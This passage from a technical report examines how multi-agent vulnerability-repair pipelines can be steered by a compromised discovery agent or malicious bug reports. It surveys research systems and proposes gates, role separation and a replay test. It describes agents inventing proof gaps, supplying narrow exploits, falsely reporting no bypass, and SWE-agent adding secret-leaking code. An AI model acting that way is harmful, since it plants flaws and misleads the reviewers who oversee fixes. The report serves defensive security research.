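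*Security Model*, the documentation of an open-source review tool, describes how the tool applies several of these rules. The tool wraps code in randomly generated markers to separate it from instructions. A coordinator passes messages between agents, rejects any output without a valid provenance marker, and requires replies to follow a template exactly. Another check looks for agents that rate an unrealistic share of their findings as severe. The tool fully enforces its rules only as a plugin for Claude Code. In Cursor, another coding tool, most of them are advice that the agent may ignore. The documentation gives no measurements of how well the rules work in Claude Code or Cursor.

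A digital signature can't replace these rules. It proves that the holder of a particular key sent a finding and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an outsider from submitting findings under the agent's name, but a compromised agent has a valid key and can use it to sign false findings.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* requires support from at least two independent sources before a stored claim gains authority. The sources must use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains. This may not be enough in a vulnerability pipeline. If the discovery agent and the validator both rely on the same hostile comment, the finding has two valid signatures based on a single false source.

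Some official guidance favours giving findings more influence. *AGENTSEC09-BP03 Implement continuous security validation with automated remediation*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, recommends delivering each validated finding with a ready-made fix. It also lists separating repair from discovery as a common mistake, because the people who fix the flaw may lack context and repair only the symptom. This concern is reasonable, but a pipeline can pass on context without giving the finding authority over the fix. The repair agent can receive the evidence immediately, then receive the explanation and suggested fix after it has recorded its own diagnosis.

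### A diagnosis that doesn't depend on the finding

*EviRepair*, published in October 2026, treats every claim in a vulnerability report as a hypothesis. A coordinating agent reads the report and the code, then suggests where an attack might enter and what it might reach. Three agents investigate these suggestions without seeing one another's findings:

- One checks whether an attacker's input can reach the dangerous operation.
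- One writes a program that reproduces the flaw, along with an oracle that defines both vulnerable and safe behaviour, and runs them on the original code.
- One works out which inputs the repaired program must block and which it must still accept.

A reviewing agent then checks that all the evidence concerns the same flaw, partly by running the reproduction again. It doesn't treat agreement between agents as evidence, and it never confirms a claim that only the report supports. The confirmed evidence becomes a fixed description of the flaw, which the repair stage uses to write and test a patch. Another agent reviews the patch using this description, the test results and the changed lines, but doesn't see the reasoning of the agent that wrote the patch.

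The table shows the share of vulnerabilities that *EviRepair* and two general coding agents repaired, averaged over the same three models.

| System | PatchEval (230 tasks) | SEC-bench (300 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| *EviRepair* | 79.1% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Codex | 70.0% | 62.6% |

In PatchEval, the agents received only a written description and the repository, with no PoC. The results suggest that a repair agent can often correct a flaw without a discovery agent's suggested fix or test. *EviRepair* helped most when the right place for the fix was far from where the flaw appeared, as in the length-check example.

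The researchers also replaced groups of agents with a single agent in tests of GLM-5.2 on PatchEval. The repair rate fell from 73.0% to 69.1% when one agent did the whole diagnosis, to 67.8% when one agent did the whole repair stage, and to 60.9% when one agent did everything. The last result is identical to OpenCode's in all three programming languages, so it may also reflect other differences between the systems.

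None of these tests used a deliberately false report. The three diagnosing agents work separately, but they all receive the report and the coordinator's suggestions, so a misleading report could send all three to the wrong place. The repair stage can't revise the diagnosis, so if the reviewing agent accepts a false cause, the later agents will test their patch against it.

*ExploreRepair* (2026) has its agents propose complete patches from different kinds of evidence before combining their work. One agent writes a test from its own diagnosis and runs it on the vulnerable code. A final agent checks the conflicting claims against the repository before producing the patch. It would therefore weigh a false cause against other explanations, although agents that start from the same misleading report might still agree on it.

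### OpenAI's scanner example

OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026), a worked example from August, puts more ordinary code between the agents. The scanners Semgrep and Bandit examine five source files from two deliberately vulnerable projects. The workflow pins each project to one version and stores a *hash* (a short value that changes if anyone edits the file) for every approved file. A program checks each scanner result against these files and records the result's exact location, the file's hash and the rule that produced the result.

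A managing agent assigns each result to a specialist agent for authentication, injection or configuration flaws. The specialist lists any *proof gap*, a missing fact that could change the verdict. A validator then marks the result as confirmed, not actionable or in need of review. The validator can add gaps but can't remove them, because a program keeps every gap even if the validator disagrees with the specialist.

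In one case, the code read a login token without checking its signature, but only after another service had accepted the token. The approved files didn't include that service's code, so the agents couldn't tell whether it checked the signature properly, and the result stayed in review. Of ten results, the workflow confirmed six, dismissed two and left two in review.

Only confirmed findings can enter the repair prompt. A program writes the prompt, and a person can read it before asking Codex to make the fixes. In the example, the prompt covers the four confirmed findings from one project. It limits product changes to the listed files and has the repair agent write the regression tests.

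The hashes prove which code the agents examined, but not that they understood it. The validator, which OpenAI calls independent, sees the specialists' conclusions and by default runs on the same model. It may therefore share the specialists' errors, even though it is instructed to treat their conclusions as hypotheses.

The rule on gaps could also help an attacker. A compromised discovery agent in the specialists' position could invent a gap for a real flaw, and the finding would never reach repair. A team that adopts this rule should let a person or a separate test clear a gap, and set a deadline for clearing it.

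### Where a patch may make changes

A program can check whether a patch changes only permitted files and functions before anyone judges what the patch does. The permitted list should come from the independent diagnosis, and the team should exclude some files in advance, such as build scripts and release settings.

*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk in Language Model-Based Automated Program Repair* (2025) tested malicious bug reports on the repair agent SWE-agent. All ten reports that targeted the automatic build and test system led the agent to add code that could leak secrets or let an attacker run commands in a poorly isolated test environment. Tests therefore need strict limits too, even though they aren't part of the released product.

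These limits can't stop a harmful edit in a permitted place. The length check is in the function that handles image comments, and the correct patch belongs in that function too, so limits that allow the patch also allow a harmful change to the check. The pipeline therefore has to examine what a patch does as well as where it makes changes.

### Who writes the tests

A test that fails before a patch and passes after it proves only that the patch changed the behaviour the test measures. If the discovery agent wrote both the test and the patch, it also chose that behaviour. In the length-check example, the supplied test passes when the check is removed and fails with the correct patch.

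The repair agent, or preferably a separate testing agent, should write the acceptance tests from the independent diagnosis and the product's documented rules. The supplied file can still serve as evidence of the crash.

*SoK* (Khurana and Jain, 2025), a review of agents that find and fix vulnerabilities, ranks the verification of a fix on five levels. The table's last column applies these levels to the patch that deletes the length check.

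| Level | What the team checks | Would it catch the deleted check? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program still runs | No |
| 2 | The original exploit no longer works | No, because the 260-byte comment no longer causes a crash |
| 3 | Existing features still work | Only if a test includes a comment that is too long |
| 4 | Fuzzing or scanning finds no vulnerabilities | Probably, if the fuzzer generates long comments |
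| 5 | The patch removes the cause and blocks variants of the exploit | Yes, if the variants include much longer comments |

Running the original file in an AddressSanitizer build would strengthen level 2, because the tool would probably report the four bytes that land outside the buffer.

### New variants of the exploit

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a patch stopped the reported attack but not a close variant. The library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and an archive could contain a file name such as `../escape.txt` that placed the file outside the intended folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path starts with the folder's path. But `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also starts with `/tmp/x/target`, so an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder with a similar name. The developers fixed this more than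 nine years later by including the separator after the folder's name in the comparison.

*P2Patch* is a repair system that looks for such gaps. One agent writes an exploit, another patches the program, and the first then attacks the patched version. Each new exploit that works becomes a permanent test that later patches must pass. The researchers ran the system on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41 runs, the attacking agent broke a patch that had blocked the original exploit. The system checked that these exploits worked but not that each was truly different, so the researchers treat 41% as an upper limit.

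The evaluation of *P2Patch* used separate exploits that neither agent had seen. With one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, a single repair attempt blocked an average of 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix blocks, while *P2Patch* blocked 84.7%. For attacks that the official fix leaves open, the rate rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. The average cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per vulnerability.

An exploit can also narrow the repair. In one case, a repair agent given the exploit closed only one attack route, while an agent given only the written finding closed several. The attacking agent found no way around the narrower patch, so the system accepted it. A compromised discovery agent could deliberately supply a narrow exploit to get the same result, so the repair agent should look for other routes before settling on a patch.

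The system reverts any changes the attacking agent makes to the product and any changes the repair agent makes to the exploits, so neither agent can succeed by altering the other's work. But *P2Patch* uses the same agent for the first exploit and the later attacks. If that agent were compromised, it could report that it had found no way around a bad patch. A pipeline that has to resist steering should use separate agents for discovery and for attacking the patch.

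### Removed checks and other silent failures

Even honest repair agents produce patches that pass the tests but are insecure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem et al., 2026) found 170 such patches in 1,030 runs of seven agent systems, all using the older model GPT-4o-mini. In 52 of those patches, the agent had introduced a new vulnerability. The researchers chose some tasks to study particular failures, so these numbers don't give a general failure rate.

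Many of the failures began before any agent wrote code. In one, a planning agent left out the rule that users may open files only in a safe folder. The next agent implemented the plan as written, and a reviewing agent approved the result after checking that its features worked. The reviewing agents rarely objected to the flaws in the 170 patches. But the sample excludes any flaw that a reviewer caught and another agent fixed, so it can't show how often review works.

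A program can flag patches that remove protection by looking for deleted conditions, error messages and calls to security functions. It can then send each flagged patch to a person with an explanation of why the protection is no longer needed. Looking only for deleted conditions would have missed the Debian error, where the maintainer removed a function call. Legitimate patches that move a check will also be flagged, so a flag should prompt a review, not an automatic rejection.

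The program can also compare the patch with earlier security fixes. SWE-agent reintroduced the old vulnerability in response to 13 of the 14 adversarial bug reports designed to reverse an earlier fix. A rule that flags any patch removing a line from a past security fix might catch some of these cases, but this rule is this report's own suggestion and needs testing.

People still need to review patches that pass the automated checks. In *P2Patch*, two reviewers examine each of these patches for problems such as weakened security logic and altered tests. They rejected 26 finished patches from GPT-5.6-luna and one from Claude Haiku 4.5.

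### Review before a change takes effect

*SHIELDS*, the June 2026 system for hardening operating systems, screens changes both before and after an agent plans them. A fixed filter first excludes the changes that are too dangerous to automate. One agent then proposes a fix for each remaining finding, and two others judge the fix's quality and its likely effect on the whole system. According to the paper, the fix proceeds only if both approve. The first agent then makes the change, and a scanner checks whether the original problem is gone. In the best test, the system fixed 110 of 150 findings.

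The published instructions are weaker than this description. Under them, the repair agent has three chances to get a plan approved, and if the reviewers reject all three, it proceeds with its best plan anyway. To resist a compromised agent, the review has to control the permission to make changes, so that a rejected plan can't go ahead.

The reviewing agent also receives the finding's description and recommendation, and it is instructed to approve a plan that would resolve the problem. In *SHIELDS*, the description and recommendation come from an established scanner with published rules. If they came from a compromised discovery agent, "remove the length check" could seem to solve the stated problem exactly. The reviewer may reject a plan that creates new risks, but it would have to notice the risk without help from the finding.

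### Separate rights at release

A team can enforce the separation of duty from Clark–Wilson by giving each role its own account with limited rights.

| Role | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery agent | Submit findings | Edit code, set priorities or choose reviewers |
| Repair agent | Propose a change on a separate branch | Approve or merge a change |
| Reviewer | Approve or reject one exact version | Edit that version after approving it |
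| Release program | Deploy an approved version | Deploy a version without a matching approval |

The approval should include a hash of the change, so that any later edit invalidates the approval. The reviewer should see the changed lines, the independent diagnosis and any warning about removed checks before reading the discovery agent's explanation.

Human review can easily become the bottleneck. Cloudflare's pipeline passed 7,245 findings to its engineering teams. If each took half an hour to review, the work would take one person about two years, and a flooded queue would take even longer.

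A team can save time by merging duplicates and limiting how many unresolved findings one agent may have in the queue. It can also review only a sample of low-risk changes, while examining every change that removes a check or affects logins, encryption or the handling of outside files. But an attacker will try to make a harmful change look low-risk, so the pipeline should classify changes by their content and choose the samples at random.

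Careful review also delays urgent fixes, and attackers may already be exploiting the flaw. AWS recommends automated fixes partly because they can cut the time between discovery and repair from weeks to hours. A fast route for emergencies is useful, but a compromised agent will try to get its findings sent that way. The team should base the decision to use the fast route on independent evidence, such as a reproduced attack on an exposed service. It can then save time without skipping any gates by running tests in parallel and keeping a reviewer on call.

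A temporary measure can also give the team time to prepare a proper patch. For the comment crash, the team could stop loading image comments. It should choose the measure from a list of measures it has already tested, because a compromised agent might also try to get a useful feature switched off.

In a staged rollout, the release program first gives the change to a small share of users and monitors for problems. This works well for accidental faults that appear in normal use, but a planted flaw may cause no symptoms until the attacker uses it, and the attacker can wait for the full release. Rolling back to the previous version can remove the planted flaw, but it brings back the original one. It also can't undo damage already done, just as updating OpenSSL didn't repair the weak keys that an earlier version had generated.

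### The length-check example at each gate

Suppose a validator has reproduced the crash but hasn't examined its cause, and the finding arrives with a false explanation, a critical rating, a harmful patch and a matching test.

| Gate | What it does | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Keeps the file and the claimed crash, and holds back the explanation, rating and fix | The repair agent starts with an urgent request to remove the check |
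| Repair | Traces the crash to the unset pointer and keeps the check | The repair agent accepts the false cause and deletes the check |
| Change | Flags the deleted check and tries a 5,000-byte comment, which overflows the buffer | The harmful patch passes the supplied test and all the existing ones |
| Release | Gives a person the chance to ask why the check is gone | The patch reaches users with the overflow |

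The repair gate is the first to stop the harmful change, because an agent that finds the real cause has no reason to delete the check. Intake makes the agent more likely to find that cause but wouldn't stop the change by itself, because the agent could still misread the code and reach the same false conclusion.

If the repair gate fails, the checks on the change should stop the patch, as long as someone other than the discovery agent writes the tests. Without those checks, the human reviewer has to catch it, and the reviewer sees a small patch, a reproduced crash and passing tests. The staged rollout probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because ordinary images rarely contain such long comments.

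These gates limit harmful changes, but they don't limit an agent's ability to suppress real findings. Strict gates can help an attacker who wants flaws left unfixed, because each extra requirement is another reason to delay a real finding. A team should therefore also track how many confirmed flaws are unfixed and how long they have been waiting.

### A replay test

A team can measure the combined effect of its gates by running the whole pipeline twice on an isolated copy of the same code, once with an honest finding and once with an altered version. Both runs should use the same models, tools and instructions. Even two runs with the same honest finding will often produce different code, so the team should compare how the final versions behave, such as whether each one blocks a set of hidden exploits and still accepts valid files.

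The altered findings should cover different kinds of steering. One might change only the stated cause, another only the test, and another might add a false assurance or an invented proof gap. Changing one field at a time shows which fields influence the repair, and switching off one gate at a time shows how much each gate contributes. Testers should also revise their false findings after each failed attempt, because a real attacker would.

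For each pair of runs, the team records whether the final version is harmful or still vulnerable. The steering value defined at the start then becomes

*Steering = (A − H) ÷ N*

where *A* is the number of pairs in which only the altered finding led to a bad result, *H* is the number in which only the honest finding did, and *N* is the total number of pairs. Suppose that in 200 pairs, *A* is 14 and *H* is 4. The steering value is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.09.

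A small test can't prove that a pipeline is safe. If 60 independent runs with altered findings produce no bad results, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Testers would also need to repeat the test after a change to the models or the gates.

A search of one large archive of research papers found no published trial that follows a compromised discovery agent's findings through validation, repair and release and compares the results with those from an honest agent. A single search could have missed such a trial.

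The closest experiments cover only part of the pipeline. Trad and colleagues compared ordinary and altered reports on the same bugs, but without a validator. *Adversarial Bug Reports* tested the pipeline only up to the proposed patch. SWE-agent opened a pull request for each of the 51 malicious reports, and the researchers judged 46 of the patches harmful. Their counts by attack type add up to 54 reports, so the true success rate may be closer to 85% than the stated 90%. Neither experiment measured how many harmful patches would have survived independent diagnosis, new exploit variants and a reviewer who could reject them.
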